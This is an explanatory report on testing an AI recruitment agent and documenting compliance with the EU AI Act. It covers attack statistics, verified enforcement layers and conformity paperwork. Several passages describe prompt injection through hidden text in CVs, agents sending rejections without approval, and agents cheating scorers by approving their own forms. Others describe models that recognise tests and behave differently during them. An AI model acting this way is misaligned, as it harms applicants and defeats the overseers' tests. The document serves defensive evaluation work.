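This is a good reason not to make the first response depend on the definition. In either case, the provider should suspend the sending tool, revoke the account's access and tell the employer. The distinction still matters afterwards, because the two causes need different remedies. NIST may also separate them in its general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

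To find the cause, the investigator first searches everything the model had read for text that could have prompted the action. If she finds a suspicious line in a CV, for example, she recreates the task in the test environment and runs it 50 times with the line and 50 times without it. If the agent sends the file only when the line is present, the line very probably caused the violation. If it sends the file about equally often in both groups, the line was probably irrelevant, and the provider has an uninstructed violation to deal with. A result in between suggests that the line and the agent's own tendency to send the file both contributed, and the definition is of little help in classifying such a case.

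The comparison requires the full text of the CV, the prompts and the model version from the day of the incident. The National Law Review advises companies to decide before an incident occurs how they will preserve such records while meeting their privacy and data-minimisation duties. If the provider deletes rejected applicants' CVs after a month to protect their privacy, it also deletes the evidence of what the agent read. It could keep the text longer only for runs that failed a rule check, but an attack that broke no rule, such as a rigged ranking, would then be much harder to investigate.

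## How much a test result proves

Suppose the provider attacks the recruitment agent in 300 runs. In each run, hidden text in a CV tells the agent to put a weak applicant in the top ten, and no attack succeeds. An agent that obeys such text in one run out of 500 on average would still pass all 300 runs more than half the time. If the provider reports an attack success rate of zero, it therefore also has to say how large a weakness the test could have missed.

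### The upper bound after a clean result

If the runs are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of a successful attack, the probability of no success in 300 runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If 300 runs produce no successes, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a success. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs are too few to tell. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound.

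If 0.5% of the employer's 50,000 annual applications carried planted instructions, there would be 250 attempts a year, and at the upper bound about 2.5 of them would succeed. The 0.5% is deliberately pessimistic. The study of real CVs described earlier suggests 20 to 60 such applications a year, and 60 would lead to 0.6 successful attempts at the same bound.

The provider can use the same formula to work out how many runs it needs. To support the earlier example's limit of one attempt at an unapproved rejection per thousand runs, it needs 2,995 independent runs without an attempt, or about 4,700 if it wants to allow for one attempt. It has to choose between these plans before testing. If it plans 2,995 runs, sees one attempt and then keeps adding runs until the bound is low enough, a bad agent has more than a 5% chance of passing.

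### Ten runs of the same attack

The 1% bound holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 attack texts and ran each one ten times. The model's output varies, so the repeats add some information, but a text that has failed nine times will probably fail the tenth time too. Statisticians measure how similar the results of repeated runs are with the intracluster correlation, $\rho$. Here $\rho$ is 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new text, and 1 if all ten runs of a text always end the same way.

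The design effect is the factor by which this correlation shrinks the sample. With $m$ runs per text and an assumed correlation of 0.5, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

The 300 runs then provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 5.3%, so up to 13 of the 250 attempts a year could succeed.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of runs | Upper bound | Possible successes in 250 attempts |
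|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 13 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 24 |

The testers can't tell from this test which row applies. To estimate the correlation, they would compare how much results vary between texts with how much they vary between runs of the same text, and here nothing varies. The usual error bars fail for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error that corrects for clusters, but it depends on how far each score lies from the average, so 300 zeros produce a standard error of zero. In Miller's data from Anthropic models, where scores did vary, the correction tripled the standard error on one reading test, which is equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the questions, and raised it by only 10% on another.

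When an attack is repeated, the attempts can almost all give the same result, or they can be close to independent. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested two small open models on 13 tasks. With their strictest enforcement layer in place, they estimated that attacks on the larger model succeeded 8% of the time with either one attempt or ten, because the attacks always worked on one task and never on the other twelve. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, however, repeated attempts were close to independent.

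A tester could take a correlation from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed, or from runs with the defences off. Counting each text only once is safer, and gives the bound of 9.5%. Using the 300 runs to test 300 different texts from many families would be better still, since near-copies of one text also form a cluster. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but they soon stop adding precision. Miller works through a simple case with questions of evenly spread difficulty, in which even unlimited repeats remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

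### Several attempts at one target

An attacker who can try several times needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 25 attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%, chance of succeeding at least once. At the 5.3% rate from the clustered test, an attacker who sends 25 different texts has about a 75% chance. A clean result in 300 runs may therefore be adequate evidence that the agent resists an applicant who sends one CV, but poor evidence that it resists a thief who sends 25.

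Real success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark described earlier, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for one attempt. From this, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%. Presumably, attacks in some scenarios failed however often they were repeated. If a provider knows only the average rate, the formula therefore gives a cautious estimate for an attacker who keeps resending the same texts, but not for one who learns from each failure.

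Whether two results are comparable also depends on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study in which one jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first result was based on 392 responses to each harmful request, and the second on one. Even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The researchers then sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

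*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. It initially allowed one method a single answer per goal and another up to five searches of five rounds each, then reran both with a limit of five candidate responses. A provider that compares two versions of its agent also needs to set the same limit on attack attempts for both, or the version that faced fewer attempts will look safer.

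### Attackers outside the sample

A confidence bound applies to the population from which the testers drew their sample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining that population explicitly, through a threat model. But a real attacker searches for an attack text that works, rather than drawing one at random from the testers' population. However many known texts fail, their failures put no upper limit on the success rate of an untried one.

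In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two standard attack templates each failed in all 144 cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which put an upper limit of 2.60% on each one's success rate. (This is slightly higher than the formula above would give because the paper uses a two-sided interval.) A third well-known template succeeded in 3.37% of cases against the same model, and the paper's own automated attack succeeded more often still. The 2.60% limit therefore applied only to the two templates that failed, not to the model's overall weakness to attack. The difference between attacks can be much larger, as when CAISI's rewritten attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

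A provider could treat each red team, instead of each attack, as one observation. If three independent teams all fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 63% for the share of comparable teams that would succeed. To lower that bound to 5%, 59 independent teams would all have to fail.

A provider can more realistically claim that its system resisted a stated attacker with a stated budget. For the theft of applicants' files, the claim might read: "In May 2027, two testers who knew all prompts and tool definitions, but could not inspect the model's internals, made 400 revised attempts over five days against version 4.2 with its normal safeguards. None caused an applicant's file to leave the system." A buyer may think five days is too short, but she at least knows what the test involved. The provider shouldn't turn this result into a probability that the next attacker will fail.

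Testers can also check how much the result depends on where they planted the text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo under two attack surfaces (parts of a system that hostile text can reach), scoring both the same way. The recruitment testers could move an instruction from the CV to a reply on a calendar invitation and change nothing else. If the attack's success rate rises sharply, a result based only on CVs was too narrow.

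### Errors that a larger sample leaves in place

More runs lower the upper bound, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Five problems are common.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | It mentions a test in its reasoning, or live logs contain more attempted violations than comparable test runs | Make test cases resemble live work, and report how recognisable they are |
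| The agent cheats on the scorer | A pass disappears when someone rescores the run from independent logs | Keep the scorer's code and data out of the agent's reach |
| The test case is flawed | The attack fails even against an unprotected agent | Check that the goal is reachable, and read a sample of failed attacks |
| The test used different safeguards from the product | The test record doesn't match the live configuration | Test the released configuration, and label every run with a safeguard off |
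| Developers knew the attacks | The agent does much worse on withheld or new attacks | Base the release decision on attacks the developers haven't seen |

### Models that recognise a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. It reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these figures as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests unprompted.

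A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave that reason in AISI's experiments.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments on both sides. In one, inserting or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

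A model's silence about a test is weak evidence that the test didn't affect its behaviour. The same paper cites research suggesting that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if their output never mentions one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

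The recruitment agent's test environment contains obvious clues that it is a test. Its applicants have email addresses ending in .test, which helps containment but would not appear in real applications. If a language model wrote all the CVs, they probably sound alike too. The provider can show the agent ordinary-looking addresses and have the test mail system replace them with .test addresses after each call. It can also run the EvalDetectBench software, which works with any test written for Inspect, and report the score beside the violation rate, as Li and colleagues recommend. They found that the choice of questions and of real sessions can bias the score, so the provider should select the questions for its own model and, if possible, use real sessions from the same model family.

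Live logs are a more direct check, because the enforcement layer records the attempts it blocks in real use. Suppose the approver is absent in both settings, and the agent attempts an unapproved rejection in one test run per thousand but in ten live runs per thousand. Something in the test then made the agent behave better, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested.

### Passes and failures with the wrong cause

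An agent can pass a test by exploiting the scorer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) groups known cases by cause, such as a reference answer the agent can read from inside the test environment. It turns them into 30 yes-or-no questions to answer before releasing a benchmark. The recruitment test with 300 separate approval forms could have a similar flaw. An agent that fills in the "approved" field itself would pass unless the scorer accepts only approvals from the recruiter's own login.

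*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking a benchmark's recorded scores using the saved steps, the grading code and repeated runs. This can catch a pass that the benchmark's own grader doesn't reproduce. Another warning sign is a gap between scores on visible and held-out checks. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an existing benchmark uses this gap to measure cheating by coding agents. Testers can also try the scorer on a dummy agent that breaks every rule. If the dummy passes any case, the scorer needs repair before anyone trusts its other results.

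Scorers also make mistakes. If a scorer detects only 80% of successful attacks, the 1% bound becomes about 1.25%. Aljumaily and colleagues' scorer counted a falsified report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on such fixed yes-or-no criteria. Scorers' errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, but a scorer that is 80% accurate on each reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

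Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not finish the harmful task. WASP's developers called this "security by incompetence". A provider could lose this protection by switching to a better model. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes trials in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default prompt. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had often put off financial actions because it lacked details, so they added a prompt that told it to act without asking for clarification.

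A flawed test case can also make an agent look less useful than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the planted text replaced the contents of the bill the user wanted to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) draws on 17 benchmarks for a checklist with separate checks for whether the tasks and the scoring are valid.

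According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, AgentDojo takes the useful precaution of also running the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, to check whether they are achievable. The recruitment testers can go further by running their 300 attacks against a copy of the agent with its defences off. If the attacks fail there too, the clean result is no evidence that the defences work.

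A result also depends on which safeguards were on. AISI's tests with the cyber filters off may overstate the risk from the same models in commercial use. A recruitment company is more likely to understate the risk, for example by testing with a supplier's injection filter and later moving the agent to a cheaper service without one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends also reporting the exact trust boundary with security claims, meaning the line between the trusted and untrusted parts of the system.

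It is hard to establish whether developers knew the attacks in advance, because suppliers seldom publish their training data. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret. But if models also learn what evaluations look like, a new attack in a familiar format may still be too easy to resist. Testers should therefore vary the setting and the task as well as the wording.

### What a verified enforcement layer adds

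When ordinary software can check a rule, a provider can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on a sample of attacks. In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiments, the two models behind the strictest layer proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the attacker reached the goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. All these successes came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and wrote a false one. The experiments used only two small models and fixed attacks, but the layer's decisions don't depend on how well the model resists attack.

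The layer still has to be correct. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that, of 33 working variants of the attacks, a layer with naive checks on the arguments would allow 18, one with hardened checks would allow six, and the strictest layer would allow one. All three were ordinary deterministic software, so determinism alone does not guarantee that a layer will block every attack.

A mathematical proof can close part of this gap. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote an enforcement layer in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs about its own programs. They proved that the layer allows a call only if it meets the written policy, regardless of the earlier steps. If the data needed for a decision are missing or malformed, the layer blocks the call. On a set of customer-service tasks, unprotected agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something,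 while agents with the layer executed none. This result follows from a proof, unlike the zero in 300 runs, so it would still hold after a million attempts if the proof's assumptions hold.

Sankar and colleagues state those assumptions: the formal policy has to express what people want, the software that supplies the facts has to report them correctly, and every consequential call has to pass through the layer. A language model drafted their policies and people corrected them, but the proofs can't reveal a rule that everyone forgot. A layer that provably enforces the loose approval rule described earlier would still let all 300 rejections through after one approval, and a proof about the email tool wouldn't cover calendar invitations.

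Proofs about agents that run their own commands need more assumptions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes its effects, and applies them only if the policy allows. The researchers proved several properties of the policy engine, for instance that a refused action leaves its security state unchanged. But they checked the step that infers a command's meaning from its effects only by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs. They also assume that the operating system, the tracing software and the network proxy can be trusted. The reported 100% block rate covers only attacks the system can model, and excludes those that are harmful purely because of their meaning.

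Sankar and colleagues found the same limit. In customer-service and travel tasks where the harm lay in the agent's written response, attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the layer and 41.0% without it. The success rate of direct prompt injection overall fell further, from 57.9% to 5.9%, in a version that gave agents no permission to change anything. However, completion of ordinary tasks in that version fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the customer-service tasks, where the policy allowed changes, completion fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the layer's refusals included an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

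For the recruitment agent, a proof could therefore cover the rule that the agent sends no rejection without the recruiter's approval, and the provider could test the proof's assumptions by comparing the layer's log with the mail server's. A proof could not cover the 300 attacks on the ranking, because the agent makes only permitted calls when a planted line moves an applicant up. For those attacks, the provider has to rely on the statistical bound and on what its testers tried.

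## Turning test results into evidence of compliance

If a market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) examines the recruitment agent, it will want to know whether the agent meets Articles 9 and 15. An attack success rate or a pass^k score can't show this on its own. The provider has to connect each result to a requirement, explain why the result is good enough, and update the explanation when the agent changes.

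### Which test supports which requirement

| Test | Requirement | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with recruiters' rankings | Article 15(1) and (3): accuracy | The agent ranks honest applicants much as recruiters do | Whether the recruiters were fair, and whether the agent kept to its boundary |
| pass^k | Article 15(1): consistency; 15(3) if declared | The agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task | Other tasks and later versions |
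| Failed services and tools | Article 15(4): faults | Emails wait while the approval service is down | Faults that nobody simulated |
| Tasks with an awkward permitted route | Article 9, and 15(4) on a broad reading | The agent rarely tries to overstep under these pressures | How often such pressures arise in real use |
| Calls sent straight to the enforcement layer | Article 15(4) and (5) | This version blocks the listed calls | Routes around the layer, and harm through permitted calls |
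| Adaptive attacks | Article 15(5): prevention | The agent resists a stated attacker with a stated budget | Better attackers and new entry points |
| Incident drills | Article 15(5): detection, response and recovery | Staff notice a planted attack and undo its effects | Attacks unlike the drill |
| Metrics and limits fixed before testing | Article 9(8) | The provider didn't fit the limit to the result | Whether the limit is strict enough |
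| Samples of live logs | Article 15(1): performance throughout the system's life | Live behaviour resembles the tests | Rare violations, and harm that no rule describes |

The other rows are much weaker evidence without the row on Article 9(8), although that row isn't a test. A dated test report doesn't prove that the team set the limits before testing, since it could have written both on the same day. The provider should store the limits separately, in a system that records the time of each change, and have the responsible manager sign them before the first run.

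### Whether staying within the boundary counts as accuracy

It is unclear whether an agent that finishes a task by breaking a rule counts as accurate for the declaration that Article 15(3) requires.

There is a good case for counting the violation as an error. The recruitment agent's outputs include the emails it sends and the files it opens, so an unapproved rejection is a wrong output, just as a wrong label is for an image classifier. A declaration that ignores violations can also mislead buyers, since some models in Cao and colleagues' tests completed most tasks but often broke a rule while doing so.

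The wording of the Act supports the opposite reading. Article 15 treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three properties, and its paragraph 3 requires a declaration only for accuracy. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the required technical documentation, also separates the metrics for accuracy from those for robustness and other requirements. A combined figure would also be harder to use. If it fell from 90% to 85%, the employer couldn't tell whether the rankings had become worse or the agent had started sending emails without approval.

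A provider also has a commercial reason to declare as little as possible, because an injured applicant's lawyer could compare every declared figure with the agent's record. Nannini and colleagues expect failure to meet Article 15 to be strong evidence of a defect under the revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026.

The narrower reading of "accuracy" is probably correct, but the provider must still state the expected level of robustness in the instructions for use. The simplest solution is to print two figures side by side, for example "completed 94% of test tasks; completed 91% without attempting a forbidden call". The provider also has to describe the tasks, because a set with many absent approvers and tempting shortcuts will produce a lower second figure than a set of routine vacancies.

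### Setting a limit when the law requires an "appropriate" level

A provider can work backwards from the harm it could justify. If an occasion for a violation arises $N$ times a year across all its customers, and it could defend no more than $H$ violations a year, the permitted rate per occasion is

$$p = \frac{H}{N}$$

$H$ depends on how severe the harm is and whether it is reversible. The state of the art also limits what the provider can call appropriate. If an inexpensive safeguard would prevent most of the remaining violations, the provider will find it hard to justify omitting it on the grounds that the violation rate is already below $p$, especially under Article 15(4), which requires the agent to be "as resilient as possible".

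Suppose the provider has 20 customers like the employer in the example. Each receives 50,000 applications a year for 125 vacancies, and one vacancy in five closes while the approver is away. Each also receives 60 CVs a year with planted instructions and attracts one thief, who sends 25 hostile CVs.

| | Rejections without approval | Applicant's file sent to an outsider | Ranking changed by a planted instruction |
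|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: up to 300 people at once | Very high | Moderate: usually one person loses an interview |
| Reversible | Partly, with a prompt correction | No | Yes, until the interviews |
| Occasions a year | 500 vacancies | 500 attempts | 1,200 attempts |
| Limit | The agent tries in at most 0.1% of runs, and the layer blocks every try | No success in testing, and no wrong answer from the layer | At most 1% of attempts succeed |
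| Main evidence | About 3,000 clean runs and tests of the layer | Review or proof of the layer's code, then adaptive attacks | About 300 different attack texts, none successful |

For rejections, the limit on attempts protects applicants if the layer fails. If a faulty update left the layer open for a month, about 42 vacancies would close while the approver was away. The chance of at least one batch of rejections going out in that month would be 4% with an attempt rate of 0.1%, and 57% with a rate of 2%. The provider can therefore defend the figure of 0.1% by stating how long a fault might go unnoticed.

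For the stolen file, the provider might decide that it could justify at most one theft in 20 years across all customers, which gives a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 independent runs without a theft, more than a realistic attack campaign can provide. The provider therefore has to base its claim on the enforcement layer's check of each recipient's address, which is cheap and well understood. Without this check, a provider would struggle to call its security appropriate, however well its model resists attack.

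The ranking has no equivalent check, so the provider has to accept some failures. At a 1% success rate, twelve planted instructions a year would succeed among a million applications. If recruiters noticed half of these when reading the shortlisted CVs, the other six would affect who gets an interview. Accepting that risk may be defensible, but not if the provider skips an easy precaution such as removing text that a human reader couldn't see.

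All these limits depend on the number of customers. With 200 employers instead of 20, the same 1% would mean 120 successful manipulations a year, so the provider should recalculate as sales grow. It should also check whether failures are concentrated in particular groups of applicants. The error rate could be 1% overall but 10% among applicants with two surnames, for instance because the layer fails to match their names to their email addresses. The European Commission's annex requires accuracy figures for the groups on which the system will be used, and metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts.

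### Where the evidence goes

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. The test evidence fits into the following points:

| Evidence | Place in Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Inventory of connected systems; permission table | 1(b) and 2(b) |
| The supplier's model and how the provider uses it | 2(a) |
| Position of the enforcement layer in the system | 2(c) and 2(h) |
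| The recruiter's approval step | 2(e) |
| Changes planned in advance | 2(f) |
| Test procedures, data, metrics, logs and reports | 2(g) |
| Known weaknesses and results for particular groups | 3 |
| Reasons for each metric and limit | 4 and 5 |
| Changes since the first release | 6 |
| Standards applied, or the solutions used instead | 7 |
| Plan for monitoring after release | 9 |

Point 2(g) requires the responsible people to date and sign all test reports. An automated pipeline may produce thousands of results a month, so someone has to compile each release's results into a report and take responsibility for it. Point 2(b) requires the provider to record trade-offs. If the enforcement layer wrongly holds 2% of final replies, that error rate and the reason for accepting it belong in the file.

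Point 7 will take a lot of work for early products, because if no harmonised standard exists, the provider has to describe in detail how it meets each requirement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new deadline of 2 December 2027 is fixed regardless of when standards are published, so the provider shouldn't count on another extension. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains how to structure and retain these documents in its *Technical documentation guideline*.

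The employer receives the much shorter instructions for use under Article 13. These should contain the declared figures with their test conditions, the known weaknesses, and the permissions that the employer must not widen. For example, the provider might warn that hidden text in a CV can occasionally change a ranking and state that the recruiter should read every shortlisted CV in full. The provider should leave out the wording of successful attacks, because the instructions may reach thousands of recruiters and, through them, applicants.

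### When a provider may assess itself

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its system meets the requirements before putting it on the market. For recruitment and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires internal control, which means the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body, even if it has applied no harmonised standard.

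Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, have stricter rules. Providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law covering that product. According to the European Parliament and Council, this also applies if the system appears in Annex III.

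Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is sold as software and belongs to the Cyber Resilience Act's "important" or "critical" product classes, the Act's assessment procedures can take precedence for its cybersecurity. A provider could then do its own assessment of the agent's accuracy but need an outside assessment of its security. A recruitment agent probably doesn't belong to either class, but an agent built into a password manager might.

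Internal control has three steps, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for controlling design, testing and changes, complies with Article 17. Second, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the agent meets the requirements. Third, it checks that the actual development process and the monitoring plan match the documentation. This third step would catch a provider that documents an adaptive attack campaign before every major release but skipped the last two campaigns. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified quality management system under the Omnibus.

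After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and registers the agent in an EU database. At that point, the evidence may not have been seen by anyone outside the company. But authorities can later demand the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to recruitment systems if internal control proves ineffective. The provider should therefore write the documentation for a reader who knows nothing about the product and has no reason to trust the company.

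### Using the model supplier's test results

Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, examined a recruitment system built on another company's model. They conclude that the company that builds the system remains responsible for its compliance but may lack the information to demonstrate that compliance. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a list of questions that helps a provider identify missing information before the assessment.

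The supplier's results are still useful in the file. The recruitment company can use them to justify its choice of model, for instance if the model resisted injection better than its competitors in a test with the same number of attempts. They can also cover matters that the company can't investigate, such as how the supplier screened its training data for poisoned documents. Finally, they can help the company plan its own tests. If the supplier reports that its model often misreads automatic replies as permission, the company's testers should start with those replies.

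A supplier's test result can't show that the recruitment agent respects its permission table. Before citing such a result, the provider should check that the test used the exact model version in the product and that any filters used in the test are also active in the service it buys. Nannini and colleagues stress that a provider's duty to manage risks extends beyond what the supplier discloses. If the supplier won't say how it tested for injection, the provider has to run more tests of its own or choose another model.

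Tools raise a similar problem. The Act requires a provider to have agreements with its suppliers, which assumes that the provider knows who they are. Nannini and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent that finds and connects to new tools while it runs, because the agent may already be using tools that are not on the list that was assessed. The recruitment agent avoids this problem because the last row of its permission table blocks every unlisted tool.

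### What reopens the file

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same employer keeps using the agent. The Act defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

Three changes to the recruitment agent illustrate the definition. If the provider corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt and the tests give the same results, it only has to record the change. If it adds a payroll connector so that the agent can propose salaries, the intended purpose has changed and the provider needs a new assessment. If it replaces the language model, the need for a new assessment depends on the test results. If the new model attempts unapproved rejections in 1% of runs instead of 0.1%, the change affects compliance.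 If the new model meets every limit, the provider can argue that the change doesn't affect compliance.

The provider's position is stronger if it planned the replacement. The first file could state that the provider may move to a later model from the same supplier, with the same tools and rules, once that model has passed every test at the original limits. Article 43(4)'s exemption for changes determined in advance covers systems that continue to learn after release, which the recruitment agent doesn't do, so the provider would have to rely on the words "foresee or plan" in the general definition of substantial modification. A plan to use "any suitable model" would probably be too vague, because it describes neither the change nor its effect on performance. The Commission has to publish guidance on substantial modification, but Nannini and colleagues found no timetable for it. AESIA's *Conformity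 assessment guideline* has a section on the subject.

Accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour without a software update. Suppose the provider lets the recruitment agent keep notes on what each recruiter likes. After a year, the notes might amount to a preference for applicants from two universities. Nannini and colleagues regard learning within a session and retrieving documents as normal behaviour if the provider tested and documented them. They treat memory that shifts the agent's behaviour over time as one of the hardest cases. They report that Spain's data protection authority wants such memory separated by user and purpose, with strict retention periods and a way to erase it. A provider that follows this advice can also reset the agent to the state it was in when assessed.

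Monitoring after release, which Article 72 requires, can also contradict the file. If live logs contain ten times as many attempted violations as the tests, the provider has to correct the risk assessment and probably the declared figures, even if the layer blocked every attempt.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify authorities of serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Three hundred unapproved rejections would not necessarily qualify, but they could if the ranking behind them was discriminatory.

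Where the Cyber Resilience Act applies to the agent, Constantin reports that an actively exploited vulnerability requires a warning to the national response team within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, with penalties of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Act covers the product and not how a customer deploys it, so an employer's decision to give the agent too much access would not in itself be reportable. If a planted line in a CV caused the agent to leak files, the breach might also require a notice to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The provider and the employer should agree beforehand who sends which report.

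### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues claim that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently comply. Drift here means a gradual change in how an agent behaves, for instance through memory or new ways of combining tools. They argue that if a provider can't detect that an agent has left the range of behaviour the provider assessed, it can't demonstrate effective oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging or monitoring.

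The paper was wrong to say "currently", even in April 2026. It describes the requirements as already binding, but elsewhere gives August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems. The Omnibus has since postponed this to December 2027 for recruitment. The claim is better read as a prediction about agents on sale after that date.

The prediction is sound for an agent whose drift is untraceable, because a provider that can't tell whether its agent meets the requirements can't show that it does. It is harder to say how many agents have untraceable drift. The paper gives $k^n$ as the maximum number of possible sequences for an agent with $k$ tools and $n$ steps. For six tools and ten steps that is about 60 million, too many to test. But the Act doesn't require exhaustive testing, and according to the paper, a provider need not solve these problems before release, only address them as far as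 the requirements demand.

The paper recommends saving versions of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including its tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with a baseline. Otherwise, it warns, nobody can distinguish drift from the ordinary variation between runs. For a measurable rule, a provider can distinguish them with a fixed set of control tasks. Suppose the agent broke the rule in 1% of runs at assessment, and the provider now runs 200 independent control tasks every week. If the rate hasn't changed, the provider should expect an average of two violations a week. If it investigates whenever there are six or more, chance alone will trigger slightly less than one false alarm a year. If the true rate rises to 5%, the provider has a 94% chance of noticing in the first week. If it rises only to 2%, the chance is about one in five each week, so detection may take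 a month or two.

The recruitment agent therefore doesn't seem to belong to the class that Nannini and colleagues have in mind. It uses a fixed model version, starts each session without memory and can't add tools. The enforcement layer also applies the same rules however the model's behaviour changes. The agent's rankings can still drift in quality, for example as job descriptions change, but the provider can check for this by having the agent rank the same past applicants each month and comparing the results. The claim does look right for an agent with open-ended memory, tools it finds for itself and a model that the supplier updates without notice.

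### What a private certificate adds

A provider can also pay for certification under AIUC-1, a private standard for the security of AI agents. The consortium behind it argues that broader frameworks cover committees and documentation but omit technical controls, such as checks on the arguments of tool calls and logs of prompt injections. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes the consortium's briefing, to which a Stanford laboratory and more than 40 security executives contributed.

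Neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues see a deeper mismatch between the ISO standard and the Act, because the standard addresses risks to the organisation and the Act addresses risks to other people. For example, a recruitment company could manage its own legal and financial risks well and still treat applicants badly.

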